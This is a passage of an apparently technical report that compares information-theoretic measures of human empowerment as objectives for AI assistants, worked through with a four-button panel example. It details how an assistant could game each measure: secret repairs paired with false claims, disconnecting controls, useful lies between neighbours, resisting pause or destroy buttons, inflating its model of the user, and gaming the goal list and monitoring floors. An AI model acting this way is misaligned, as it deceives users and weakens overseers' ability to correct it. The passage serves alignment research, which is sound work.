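Here T is a rule that assigns a button to each thing she might learn about the wiring, and Y is the lamp that lights. With two possible wirings there are four rules: always press left, always press right, press whichever button lights the green lamp, and press whichever button lights the red lamp. The last two always light different lamps, so choosing between them conveys 1 bit. Someone who doesn't know the wiring can follow only the first two.

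The four-button panel works in the same way if it is equally likely to follow its labels (case D) or to have its wires shifted by one device (case C). If she doesn't know which, she has 1 bit of control, because the light button starts the light or the fan, and the heater button starts the heater or moves the blind, so those two presses never have the same result. If she knows the wiring, she has 2 bits, so an assistant with this target gains 1 bit by telling her how the panel is wired.

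However, the reward exists only while the calculation treats the wiring as uncertain. If the assistant inspects the panel, finds case C and then computes the score, only one wiring remains in the calculation, so she has nothing to learn and the formula reduces to real capacity again. To keep the incentive, a designer would have to score the assistant's behaviour across a range of possible panels, based on what it knew before inspecting any of them.

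Even then, the formula assumes that she makes perfect use of whatever information the assistant passes on, so a wiring diagram deep in a manual would count as much as a clear label. The formula also allows her to be uninformed but not to hold false beliefs.

### Learning by pressing

People can also learn the wiring by trying the buttons. To credit this, a measure has to follow her presses and their results in order. The information theorist James Massey introduced a suitable quantity, directed information, which Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, define as

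I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) = Σᵢ I(Aⁱ ; Oᵢ | Oⁱ⁻¹)

Aⁱ stands for her first i actions, Oᵢ for the i-th outcome and Oⁱ⁻¹ for all the outcomes before it. Each term measures how much an observer who already knows the earlier outcomes can learn about the newest one from her actions so far. Capdepuy used this quantity in 2011 to redefine empowerment for agents that react to what they observe, according to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026).

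Suppose she presses the two-button device twice and the wiring stays the same. If she hasn't been told the wiring, the first press contributes 0 bits, because both lamps are equally likely whichever button she chooses. The result shows her the wiring, so the second press contributes 1 bit. If someone tells her the wiring before she starts, each press contributes 1 bit, for a total of 2. Over n presses the totals are n − 1 and n, so telling her always adds 1 bit, which is a small share of the score for a control she uses daily but the entire score for one she will use only once.

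Directed information ignores influence in the opposite direction, from outcomes to actions. Suppose both buttons are dead, the lamps light at random, and the assistant asks her to press the button that matches the last colour. Her two presses and the two colours then share 1 bit of ordinary mutual information, although she controls nothing. Permuter and colleagues give a conservation law that separates the two directions:

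I(Aⁿ ; Oⁿ) = I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) + I(Oⁿ⁻¹ → Aⁿ)

In this example, the whole bit is in the last term, so the assistant gets no reward for it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats influence in that direction as a separate property, called plasticity, and shows that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment.

*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) treats feedback differently. It measures empowerment as the highest mutual information between the final observation and all the actions and observations that came before it. The paper tests this measure on a simulated bridge three steps long, with water on both sides and wind that could blow the agent off course. The older measure of empowerment, which considers only action sequences fixed in advance, fell on the bridge because such sequences often end in the water. An agent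 seeking higher empowerment by that measure therefore stayed on the near side. Process empowerment rose steadily towards the open space beyond the bridge. Without wind, the two measures were equal.

On the two-press device, process empowerment is 1 bit whether or not anyone tells her the wiring, because only the final lamp colour counts and by the second press she has learned how to choose it. An assistant maximizing this measure would therefore have no reason to tell her. The measure also counts predictability that she does not control. Suppose the buttons have no effect on the colour, which is set at random on the first press and then stays the same. The first colour then predicts the second, so process empowerment is still 1 bit. Tiomkin and colleagues note that their measure includes the influence of observed states as well as actions. They describe a variant that would remove the influence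 of observed states, but keep the original because it suits a known algorithm.

A third option is to compute empowerment from an agent's current beliefs about what it cannot see. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) does this for an agent on a small grid with two food sources, which can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. The calculation projects the agent's belief through each possible sequence of five actions, without updating it on what the agent would see along the way. On the two-press device, a calculation of this kind gives 0 bits if she doesn't know the wiring and 1 bit if she does. It therefore rewards telling her the wiring, but doesn't count what she could find out herself.

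| Bits over two presses | She has to experiment | Someone tells her the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Directed information | 1 | 2 |
| Process empowerment | 1 | 1 |
| Belief-state empowerment | 0 | 1 |

The agent on the grid may be unsure where the food is, but it has an accurate model of how the world works and updates its beliefs correctly. A person might have a wrong model or update badly. If the calculation used whatever the person believed, belief-state empowerment would become subjective empowerment again, and an assistant could raise it by giving the person a false wiring diagram.

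### The smaller of believed and real capacity

The simplest way to handle false beliefs is to compute both capacities and keep the lower one:

Score = min( C(q), C(p) )

As before, p contains the real probabilities and q the believed ones. The panel scores 0 bits in case A, 1 in B, 2 in C and 2 in D. An assistant cannot raise the score by persuading her that a dead panel works, because the real capacity keeps the score at 0. It also cannot raise the score by giving her buttons she never hears about, because the believed capacity keeps the score low.

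An assistant can still raise the score by combining the two faults. Suppose all four buttons are dead and she knows it, so the score is 0. The assistant secretly repairs the light and the fan, then tells her that it has repaired the heater and the blind. She can now get the light, the fan or nothing, which is log₂ 3 or 1.585 bits. She expects the heater, the blind or nothing, which is also 1.585 bits. The score rises by 1.585 bits, just as it would if the assistant had told her the truth, even though she cannot operate any device on purpose.

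Case C shows the same flaw because its two capacities are equal. In case B, an assistant would earn the same extra bit whether it taught her the right wiring or the wrong wiring.

The minimum also gives the assistant no reason to correct an illusion of control. On the dead panel, the score is 0 both while she trusts the buttons and after she learns they don't work. If the dead control is an emergency stop, an assistant with no reason to tell her could be as dangerous as one with a motive to deceive her.

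### Subtracting her errors

A score can check the beliefs themselves by subtracting a penalty for every way in which they differ from reality. The usual measure of such a difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y|x) log₂( p(y|x) / q(y|x) )

The sum runs over the possible outcomes y of one action x. The score is real capacity minus the average divergence over her actions.

Permuter and colleagues recall that an investor who relies on the wrong probabilities reduces the growth rate of her wealth by at most the divergence. In a horse race where she bets all her money in proportion to her beliefs, the reduction equals the divergence. For example, if she puts only 1% of her money on a horse that is certain to win, she ends up with a hundredth of what she could have had, and the divergence is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

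If she were completely certain of something false, the divergence would be infinite. Suppose instead that for each button she gives a probability of 0.96 to the result she expects and 0.01 to each of the other four, counting "nothing happens" as a result, and that she presses all the buttons equally often. The divergence is then 0.06 bits for a button that does what she expects and 6.64 bits for one that doesn't. The scores are −6.64 bits in case A, −3.00 in B, −4.64 in C and 1.94 in D.

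For a given panel, the penalty disappears only when her beliefs about the buttons she presses are exactly right. Unlike capacity or the minimum, this measure therefore gives the assistant a strong reason to correct her, even about a dead panel, where telling her the truth raises the score from −6.64 to −0.06.

The drawback is that the penalty depends heavily on her confidence. If she gave each surprising result a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the penalty for each mistaken button would be 13.3 bits. The penalty for being slightly too confident could outweigh everything else in the score.

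An assistant could also raise the score a lot just by making her unsure. If she comes to think in case C that every button is equally likely to have any of the five results, the divergence falls to log₂ 5 and the score rises from −4.64 to −0.32. That is about two-thirds of the gain from teaching her the real wiring. Some gain is reasonable, since doubt is better than confidence in a wrong label. But telling her that the labels may be wrong is easier than explaining what the buttons do, and it leaves her unable to operate any of them on purpose.

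The designer also has to choose how much weight to give error relative to control. Both are measured in bits, but nothing in information theory requires one bit of error to cancel one bit of control. If the weight on error is too low, the assistant can again raise its score by hiding things, and if it is too high, the assistant will avoid giving her anything she might misunderstand.

### Scoring real results by her expectations

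The last candidate takes the ratio inside the formula for mutual information from her beliefs, but averages it over what really happens:

M = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂( q(y|x) / q(y) )

Here q(y) is how often she would expect outcome y overall, given how often she presses each button. With the same beliefs as before, M is 0 bits in case A, 0.49 in B, −4.63 in C and 1.96 in D.

M is the average number of times a stake doubles per round in the following bet. A friend who shares all her beliefs sees which device started and bets on which button she pressed. The friend divides the whole stake among the four buttons according to those beliefs, and the correct button pays four times the money on it. In case D, the stake grows by a factor of 3.88 each round. In case A, nothing happens whatever she presses, so the friend spreads the money evenly and breaks even. In case B, the friend wins when the light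 comes on and breaks even otherwise. In case C, the friend confidently backs the wrong button and keeps 4% of the stake.

False beliefs can never raise M above the real mutual information. The proof uses a bound from Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, a paper on sending information through noisy channels. Let r(x|y) be the probability that the friend gives to button x after seeing outcome y. By Bayes' rule,

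r(x|y) = p(x) q(y|x) / q(y)

Dividing both sides by p(x) gives the ratio inside M. So M is the average of log₂( r(x|y) / p(x) ), which equals

M = H(X) + average of log₂ r(x|y)

where H(X) is the entropy of her presses. Barber and Agakov show that this expression cannot exceed I(X;Y), whatever guessing probabilities r we put into it. The reason is that the difference is itself an average divergence:

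I(X;Y) − M = Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂( p(x|y) / r(x|y) ) ≥ 0

Divergence is never negative, so M ≤ I(X;Y), and I(X;Y) is at most the real capacity. If her beliefs are true, r(x|y) equals p(x|y) and M equals the real mutual information. The proof requires her to give nonzero probability to every outcome that occurs.

Irukulapati, Secondini and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Lower Bounds on Mutual Information Accounting for Nonlinear Signal-Noise Interaction*, apply this formula to optical fibres, whose exact behaviour is too complicated to write down. They replace q with an approximate model of the fibre, and M is then a rate that a receiver built for that model can achieve on the real fibre, which they call mismatched decoding. They estimate M by simulating many transmissions and averaging the logarithm, so they never need the real probabilities in closed form. This would be an advantage for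 an assistant, which would need only a record of presses and results and an estimate of her beliefs to calculate M. An assistant with a poor model of the world could not inflate it.

Outside telecommunications, *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) uses a related quantity to measure integrated information, a concept from brain research. This report puts a person's beliefs about her own actions in the place of q, a construction that does not come from this literature.

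*Quantized Precoding for Multi-Antenna Downlink Channels with MAGIQ* (2017) gives a formula for generalised mutual information, which refines M by raising every q(y|x) to a power s and choosing the s ≥ 0 that gives the highest score. M is the case s = 1. Setting s to 0 ignores her beliefs, and a very high s treats them as certain. On the panel, this measure gives 0 bits in case A, 0.5 in B, 0 in C and 2 in D, which is half a bit for each device she can operate on purpose. The score also no longer depends on how confident she is.

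Generalised mutual information is only one way to score a mismatch. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (2020) distinguishes it from the mismatch capacity, the highest rate that any code could achieve with a given wrong model. No general formula for the mismatch capacity was known in 2019, according to *A Regression Approach to Certain Information Transmission Problems*.

The table compares all the measures on the panel. The capacities and their minimum assume she is certain, as in the earlier calculations. The measures below them use the 0.96 and 0.01 probabilities.

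| Measure (bits) | A: all dead, trusted | B: three thought dead | C: miswired | D: as labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed capacity | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real capacity | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Side information, wiring already fixed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Smaller of believed and real | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real capacity minus divergence | −6.64 | −3.00 | −4.64 | 1.94 |
| Mismatch score M | 0 | 0.49 | −4.63 | 1.96 |
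| Generalised mutual information | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| *Devices she can operate on purpose* | *0* | *1* | *0* | *4* |

Only the last three measures distinguish the miswired panel from the working one. On the panel, M equals the divergence score plus one term, the divergence between how often each result really occurs and how often she expects it overall. This term cancels the penalty for mistakes that apply to all the buttons alike. In case A it is the full 6.64 bits, so M is 0 whether she trusts the dead panel or knows that it is dead. The proof shows that M gives no reward for making her believe a dead panel works, but M also gives none for correcting that belief.

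### Fitting the world to her beliefs

M and the divergence score both rise when beliefs and reality agree, and an assistant can bring about that agreement by changing either one. In case C, it could rewire the panel to match the labels, which would help. In case B, it could disconnect the three working buttons she thinks are dead.

Disconnecting the buttons raises M from 0.49 to 0.80 bits, because her expectation that nothing will happen is now correct, and a correct expectation scores higher than a device that starts unexpectedly. The divergence score rises from −3.00 to 0.94 bits. Telling her about the buttons would raise M to 1.96 bits and the divergence score to 1.94, so an assistant that can easily explain a control will do so. The risk that it will disable the control instead is greatest when explaining is hard and disabling is easy, as with an advanced setting that few people understand.

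An assistant could also reach the same result without comparing the two options. Barber and Agakov maximise their bound in alternating steps, adjusting the channel with the guesses fixed, then the guesses with the channel fixed. In case B, an assistant using this method would first disconnect the three buttons, because no other panel scores higher with her beliefs fixed. In the second step it would find her beliefs already correct and stop at 0.80 bits, although 1.96 were available.

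The minimum does not have this particular fault. Disconnecting the buttons leaves it at 1 bit, so the assistant neither gains nor loses by doing so.

### Teaching only what scores

Each measure rewards some lessons and ignores others. In case B, explaining any one of the three unknown buttons adds 0.49 bits to M, whether the button starts a fan or sounds a fire alarm. If the score uses her actual habits instead of equal pressing, a button she never presses has no weight, and the assistant gains nothing by explaining the emergency stop. Facts missing from the list of outcomes don't count either. If the list includes "heater on" but not the cost of running it, the assistant has no reason to mention the cost.

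These measures also do almost nothing to fix the earlier problem with the off switch. Over the two periods, real capacity was 5.61 bits without a switch and 5.50 with a working switch she knew about. Her beliefs are accurate in both situations, so any measure that agrees with real capacity when beliefs are accurate will still score having no switch higher. Under the minimum, the secret switch and the dummy also score 5.61, so the working switch she knows about scores lowest.

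The divergence score is better at discouraging secrecy. If she assigns the shutdown a probability of 1% and all eight actions count equally, her ignorance lowers the score by 0.83 bits per period. The secret switch's score falls from 6 bits to about 4.3, well below the honest switch's. But if the designer gives errors a tenth of that weight, the penalty over both periods is 0.17 bits, less than the half bit the assistant gains from secrecy.

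### Errors about what she believes

Any score that uses q is only as accurate as the assistant's estimate of her beliefs. Suppose that in case C the assistant shows her a correct wiring diagram, assumes she has read it, and calculates M as 1.96 bits. If she ignored the diagram and still trusts the labels, the correct value is −4.63 bits.

The proof above doesn't rule out this error. It shows that M cannot exceed the real mutual information whatever beliefs we put into the formula, including beliefs she doesn't hold. An assistant that can choose how to model her can therefore easily score well by assuming that she understands everything it has ever displayed. Ordinary training could push it toward this assumption without any intent to deceive, because notices are easy to display and each one would count as fully understood in its model of her.

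A developer could reduce the problem by asking people, before each button press, what they expect to happen, and using their answers as q. The answers would have to come through a channel the assistant doesn't control. Otherwise it could coach people to give the right prediction just before each press, without making them any better at using the panel alone.

### Control over things she does not care about

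The simplest way to defeat most of these measures is to give each button its own tone. Suppose the tones are perfectly reliable and she knows which tone belongs to which button. If the outcome includes the tone as well as the device, it always reveals which button she pressed. Believed capacity, real capacity, their minimum and generalised mutual information are then 2 bits in all four cases. So is M, even on the miswired panel, because the friend who bets on the button can ignore the device and listen to the tone.

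The tones expose a basic weakness in M, which measures how well someone could infer the button from the result, when she needs to predict the result from the button. The divergence score is harder to inflate with tones because it depends on every part of her prediction. The tones leave it at −4.64 in case C, but they raise it by 2 bits in case A.

*Active Inference* reports a similar problem in its T-shaped maze. In a standard version of the maze, each observation is one of 24 combinations of the agent's position, its reward and the information from the cue. Each action leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has learned where the cheese is. Learning could raise empowerment only in the simplified maze with four observations.

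A robot that maximises capacity can leave a person's goals out of reach even when she understands her options perfectly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can let a person either pursue one of four goals or play with a board of seven switches that serve none of them. Over three steps, the board offers eight choices each time, or 9 bits. Help with the goals allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits (log₂ 13), because she can reach one of the four goals at one of three moments or not at all. The robot therefore chooses the board, which leaves all four goals out of reach. Their calculation uses directed information, so giving credit for learning doesn't change the result.

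*Active Inference* addresses this by computing empowerment only over the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. The tones and the board of switches would then no longer count toward empowerment. But for an assistant, the relevant preferences are those of the person it helps, so it would have to find out what she cares about before it could measure her control.

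## Measures built on the goals a person could reach

An assistant can take goals into account without trying to infer which one a person has. Heitzig and Potham give their robot a list of goals that people might have. For each goal, the robot works out how likely a person would be to reach it if she tried, and it favours situations in which she would succeed at many of them.

They proposed the measure in 2025 and revised it in 2026 as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the light is on. Goal attainment is defined step by step:

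V(g) = 1 if goal g already holds; otherwise γ × the average of V(g) over the states that may come next

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so V(g) is the probability that she reaches the goal, reduced a little for every step it takes. The average uses the way she would really behave if she wanted g, including her mistakes. Her individual power combines all the goals on the list:

Power = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

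If a person can reach any of k goals for certain and without delay, her power is log₂ k bits, the same as her channel capacity. Because the exponent ζ is greater than 1, a reliable option is worth more than several doubtful ones. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give her log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while four goals that she would each reach half the time give her log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The score can also be negative. If four outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, her power is log₂(4 × 1/16), or −2 bits. Full control over the same four outcomes would give her +2 bits, and the revised paper recommends ζ = 2 partly because of this symmetry.

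The formula follows from a list of conditions. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's measured power, and power over two unrelated situations must equal the sum of the power over each. Anyone who rejects the formula must therefore reject at least one of the conditions.

### Where her beliefs come in

The robot calculates goal attainment in two stages. It first predicts what the person would do to reach a goal, given her beliefs, and then predicts what would actually happen if she did it. Her false beliefs can therefore affect the predicted result only by changing which action she chooses.

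An example by Heitzig and Potham shows how this measure differs from capacity. A robot can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them. If the robot labels two buttons and commits to following the labels, she gets whichever task she wants and her power is 1 bit. If it responds to the buttons just as reliably but leaves them unlabelled, she has to guess. She then reaches each goal half the time, and with ζ = 2 her power is −1 bit. Doing task A without asking gives her 0 bits, so unlabelled buttons score lower than no buttons. Real capacity is 1 bit with or without the labels.

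In this model, she expects the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose that assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, and they say it is not meant to be realistic. The scores here would be the same if she expected an average action. In other cases the choice could matter, because the accuracy of a score based on what she would really do depends on the account of what she believes.

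The revised measure accepts any model of behaviour, so the false beliefs can also be about how a panel is wired.

On the four-button panel, the goals are the four devices, plus the goal that everything stays as it is. The paper requires a goal of this last kind because some goal on the list must hold in every state. It already holds, so it adds 1 to the sum in every case. If we ignore the discount and assume that she presses the light button in case B whenever she wants a device she thinks she can't operate, the scores are:

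| Case | Devices she would get if she wanted them | Σ V(g)² | Individual power (bits) | Real capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all dead, trusted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: three thought dead | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C: miswired | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D: as labelled | 4 | 5 | 2.32 | 2 |

A good measure should give this ranking. If she pressed buttons at random in case B instead, she would sometimes hit the right one by luck, and the score would be 1.13 bits.

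An assistant can't raise the score by praising a dead panel or making secret repairs. Explaining the three buttons in case B adds 1.32 bits, but disconnecting them to match her beliefs, which raised the mismatch score M, adds nothing.

Telling her that the panel in case A is dead also adds nothing to the score if she has no other way to get light or heat. But suppose there is a lamp on the table. While she trusts the panel, she presses the light button and stays in the dark. Once she knows the panel is dead, she lights the lamp and the score rises. The score also rises if she learns that an emergency stop is dead and can pull out the plug instead. Unlike M and the smaller of the two capacities, goal attainment therefore rewards telling her the truth when it would help her reach a goal on the list.

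### Shorter menus and second thoughts

An assistant that maximises capacity offers as many options as it can. One that maximises individual power limits the menu, because people make more mistakes with long ones. In the model, she picks the option she wants with a weight of e^β, against a weight of 1 for each other option, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. The best number of options is about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

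With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, which give her 2.40 bits. A menu of 100 would give her 1.51 bits, although its capacity is 6.64. But with 19 options she gets the one she wants 53% of the time. Many people would prefer a shorter menu they could use reliably, and a higher ζ would produce one.

The robot also checks whether she meant what she said. Suppose she orders task A or B, gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and discounts each step by 0.99. If the robot acts on a single order, her goal attainment is 0.891. If it requires a second, matching order and starts again when the two differ, attainment rises to 0.964. A third order lowers it to 0.958, because the delay costs more than the extra check gains. So the robot asks for one confirmation. (The 2025 version arrived at two, because its formula left out part of the delay.)

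This result assumes that the robot cares only about her present power. If it also values her future power, it will ask more often, because she keeps the choice until the robot acts. Heitzig and Potham point out that it will still obey eventually, because otherwise she couldn't reach the goal.

Binding commitments, like labels, are valuable because they let a person plan around what the robot will do. When there is one perfectly rational person and her goals don't depend on whether the robot commits, the robot gives up nothing by committing. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that, in this case, a robot that can commit to any plan at the start does best to commit to the plan it would have followed anyway.

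In a small experiment, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the map, and counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The person was simulated too, so the experiment did not test whether the robot's model of behaviour fits real people.

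### Pausing and destroying the robot

The robot usually allows a pause button but disables a destroy button. Each button adds to a person's power because it gives her one more thing she can bring about. However, she loses the robot's help temporarily if she pauses it and permanently if she destroys it.

In a numerical example from the revised paper, her power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, each button adds 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The robot enables the pause button if it expects her to press the button in fewer than about 1 in 11 periods. An approximation in the appendix implies that the robot would enable the destroy button only if she was likely to press it in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 periods.

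A robot that thinks it is very helpful will therefore be harder to pause, whether or not it is right. Measuring goal attainment removes the reward for secrecy, since a hidden switch adds nothing to what the person would achieve. But a switch she knows about can still score lower than having no switch, as in the off-switch example.

The same caution applies to anything she might use to harm herself. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. If she can otherwise reach 100 goals and the robot discounts the future by 0.99, it will hand over the pill only if it estimates her chance of taking it in any period at less than about one in a million. Few people would object to withholding the pill, but the same calculation would apply to a considered decision to give up many options.

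### From goal attainment to empowerment

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how individual power relates to empowerment. The link between them is goal revelation, which is the mutual information between a person's goal and everything that happens while she pursues it. It measures how much an observer who doesn't know her goal could learn about it by watching. They prove that

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from her actions ≤ empowerment

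The proof of the first inequality uses an observer who guesses that her goal was whichever one came about. This observer is right at least as often as she succeeds, so Fano's inequality gives an upper limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty about her goal. The second inequality holds because her goal can affect the world only through her actions. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, and her actual behaviour is one of them.

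Suppose she has one of two goals and reaches it nine times out of ten. The floor on goal revelation is then 0.531 bits, the same as the mutual information of the two-lamp device that lights the wrong lamp on one press in ten. The floor has to allow for failures like that device's because a success rate alone doesn't show what happens when she fails. If failures give no clue to her goal, the true goal revelation is higher, at 0.9 bits.

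The lower bound rises with individual power, so a robot that increases a person's power also raises the guaranteed minimum for how much the outcome reflects her goal. None of the inequalities holds in reverse.

The toggle board, whose seven switches serve none of her four goals, shows that high empowerment does not imply any goal revelation. Goal revelation is 0 bits with the board and 2 bits with help, the maximum for four equally likely goals. Yet empowerment is higher with the board than with help, at 9 bits against 3.70 over three steps and 30 bits against 5.36 over ten. A capacity-maximising robot that plans further ahead therefore has even more reason to choose the board.

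Goal revelation doesn't imply success either. With the interface that swaps two goals, it stays at 0.9 bits while her success rate falls from 90% to zero. Only the floor reflects this drop, falling from 0.531 bits to 0.

The keyboard with randomly reassigned keys in Reddy and colleagues' work is a one-step case of the same problem. They respond by adding a second quantity to the score:

Score = information from the situation to her command + information from her command to the next situation

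The added term assumes that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them. In a test on 540,000 examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games, the score's average rank correlation with task success was 0.43. In each of the five domains, people performed best with the interface that scored highest. In a further study, 12 people used a scrambled mouse that adapted to raise this score. In under half an hour it became easier to use than a random one, although the system had no information about what they were aiming at.

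This is good evidence for interfaces people use continually, but weaker evidence for a single press of a control they trust. On the miswired panel, someone who believes the labels presses the light button every time she wants light. Her commands are as steady as they would be on a working panel, so the score doesn't distinguish the two panels until she notices the fault and starts trying other buttons. Measuring goal attainment distinguishes them immediately but requires a model of what she was trying to do.

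Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how often the measures agree in environments that are random rather than designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 environments, each with 50 states to choose from. In each state, a simulated person had eight actions with random probabilities of producing five outcomes, and she chose the action most likely to produce the outcome she wanted. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments. The state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%.

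Chance alone would produce agreement in 2% of environments, so the measures are clearly related. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But every outcome in this simulation was a possible goal and no goals were swapped, so neither failure could occur. An assistant that can redesign an interface could cause either one.

### When a false belief helps

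Beliefs affect the score only by changing what people do, so a false belief raises the score if it leads people to act more successfully. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that a robot might mislead people about one another when the truth would make their goals harder to reach.

Suppose two neighbours each want to get their own harvest in before it rains. Each can help the other or work alone, and her chance of success depends on both choices:

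| | Neighbour helps | Neighbour works alone |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| She works alone | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Helping is her best choice only if she thinks her neighbour is more likely than not to help. Each correctly expects the other to work alone, so both work alone and each succeeds with probability 0.3. An assistant then falsely tells each that the other has decided to help. Both believe it and help, which raises each one's probability of success to 0.8. With ζ = 2, each neighbour's power rises by 2 × log₂(0.8/0.3), or 2.83 bits.

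To discourage such lies, the paper suggests subtracting a penalty for the divergence between people's beliefs about how others behave and the robot's model of how those others behave. The penalty doesn't apply to this lie, because the divergence is zero both before and after it. Each neighbour correctly expected the other to work alone before the assistant spoke, and each correctly expects help afterwards, because the lie led them to help each other.

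The assistant could instead have told the neighbours honestly that both would gain by helping, and offered to pass on a promise from each to the other. That would also lead to 0.8, so honesty has no advantage under the score, and any delay while the neighbours talked would count slightly against it.

The penalty works better on Heitzig and Potham's example, in which the useful lie spreads distrust. Two people can each cooperate or defect, and each does best by doing the opposite of the other. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector always succeeds and the cooperator succeeds a third of the time. If both cooperate, each succeeds three-quarters of the time, and if both defect, a sixth. The robot convinces each that the other will defect, so both cooperate and do better than they expected, while still holding a false belief about each other.

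Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that favours whoever has least power:

Combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−Power)

The sum here is over people. With ζ = 2, the lie raises combined power by 1.49 bits compared with one person defecting and the other cooperating. If each person is 99% sure that the other will defect, the divergence is 6.64 bits per person, so even a penalty weight of 0.12 would outweigh this gain.

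The penalty is smaller when the robot instills a less confident false belief. These two people will cooperate if each thinks the other is more than 60% likely to defect. If the robot raises their estimates only just above 60%, the divergence is about 1.32 bits each, and the weight must be at least 0.56 to deter the lie. A designer who bases the weight on confident false beliefs could therefore set it too low.

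The penalty compares people's beliefs with the robot's own model, so it also rewards the robot for persuading people that this model is right. That is useful if the model is accurate, but if the robot wrongly thinks that a neighbour is unreliable, it can reduce the penalty by spreading that opinion.

The penalty covers only false beliefs about people's behaviour. Someone who is always five minutes late will catch more trains if the assistant secretly sets her clock five minutes fast. She reaches more of her goals, and no penalty applies because her false belief is about the time.

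*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* says it is unclear whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's power overall. After the harvest, the neighbours might well accept that the lie was justified. But the robot could be wrong that a lie will help, and people who believe the lie would have trouble noticing the mistake.

### Who writes the list of goals

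The score depends heavily on which goals are on the list. On the miswired panel with a tone for each button, her power is 0 bits if the list contains only devices. If the list also includes hearing each tone, she can reach four more goals and her power rises to 2.32 bits, the same as on a working panel without tones.

The revised paper notes that a list of goals can distort the score by including many variations of one goal and few of another. One alternative it considers is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. On the toggle board, this would bring back the original problem. A person can reach 64 arrangements of the seven switches in three steps, which is worth 6 bits. Help with the four real goals would be worth only log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so the robot would again choose the board.

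The robot could also give more weight to the goals a person is likely to have, and update the weights as it learns about her. The paper describes this as a middle ground between pure empowerment and ordinary assistance. It would make the board of switches less attractive, but the robot would again have to guess what people want.

An assistant that influences the list of goals can directly raise its own score. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot that maximises attainment can game the choice of its goals. The people who maintain the list should therefore be independent of the robot and update the list when people turn out to want things it omits.

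### The model of the person

Individual power, like M, comes out too high if the person knows less than the robot's model assumes. In case C, the robot could earn 2.32 bits for a wiring diagram she hasn't read, when she really has 0. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns of "wishful thinking", in which training produces convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. For individual power, the model could be wrong not only about her beliefs but also about her habits, her mistakes and how she would pursue goals she has never had.

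Most of the results also assume that everyone can see the full state of the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this assumption for the person, the robot and the observer, and say that dropping it would change the calculation of goal attainment and the proof of the floor. This is the most serious gap for manipulation through information, because an assistant can hide a fact only from someone who can't already see it. Heitzig and Potham sketch a version in which a person's actions depend only on what she has observed so far, but they did not use it in their experiment.

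### Checking a deployed system

Developers can't read goal attainment off a record of use, because it includes goals that nobody pursued. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore offer a second floor on goal revelation that needs only two numbers from the logs:

Floor = P log₂(P/c) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − c))

P is the share of interactions in which people reached the goal they were pursuing. The chance rate c is the average number of goals an interaction satisfies, intended or not, divided by the number of goals on the list. If the list has four goals and each interaction satisfies one, c is 0.25. The floor is then 0.96 bits if people succeed 80% of the time and 0.21 bits if they succeed 50% of the time. A steady fall from 0.96 to 0.21 bits would be a warning sign to the developer that users were losing control.

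They recommend the floor for monitoring and not for training, because a system rewarded on a measurement has an incentive to distort it. An assistant could encourage people to choose easy goals, or influence how they later describe what they wanted. A more basic flaw is that the floor can rise when the assistant gets worse. If success falls from 25% to zero, the floor rises from 0 to 0.42 bits, because reliably giving people the wrong thing also gives some information about what they wanted. A person who reads the success rate alongside the floor would notice this, but an assistant trained on the floor alone could be rewarded for consistently failing.

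Even an accurate log can omit goals that people have given up on. In case B, someone who believes that only the light button works may never ask for the fan, so the log would contain only successes.

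## Limits on how the assistant may change beliefs

Under every measure discussed so far, an assistant can in some way gain from what it tells people or keeps from them. A designer could keep the measure and add a separate rule about communication, much as a company may pursue profit but may not lie in its advertisements. When the rule covers beliefs about a person's options, those beliefs can be checked against facts, such as whether a button starts the fan.

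### Forbidding false statements

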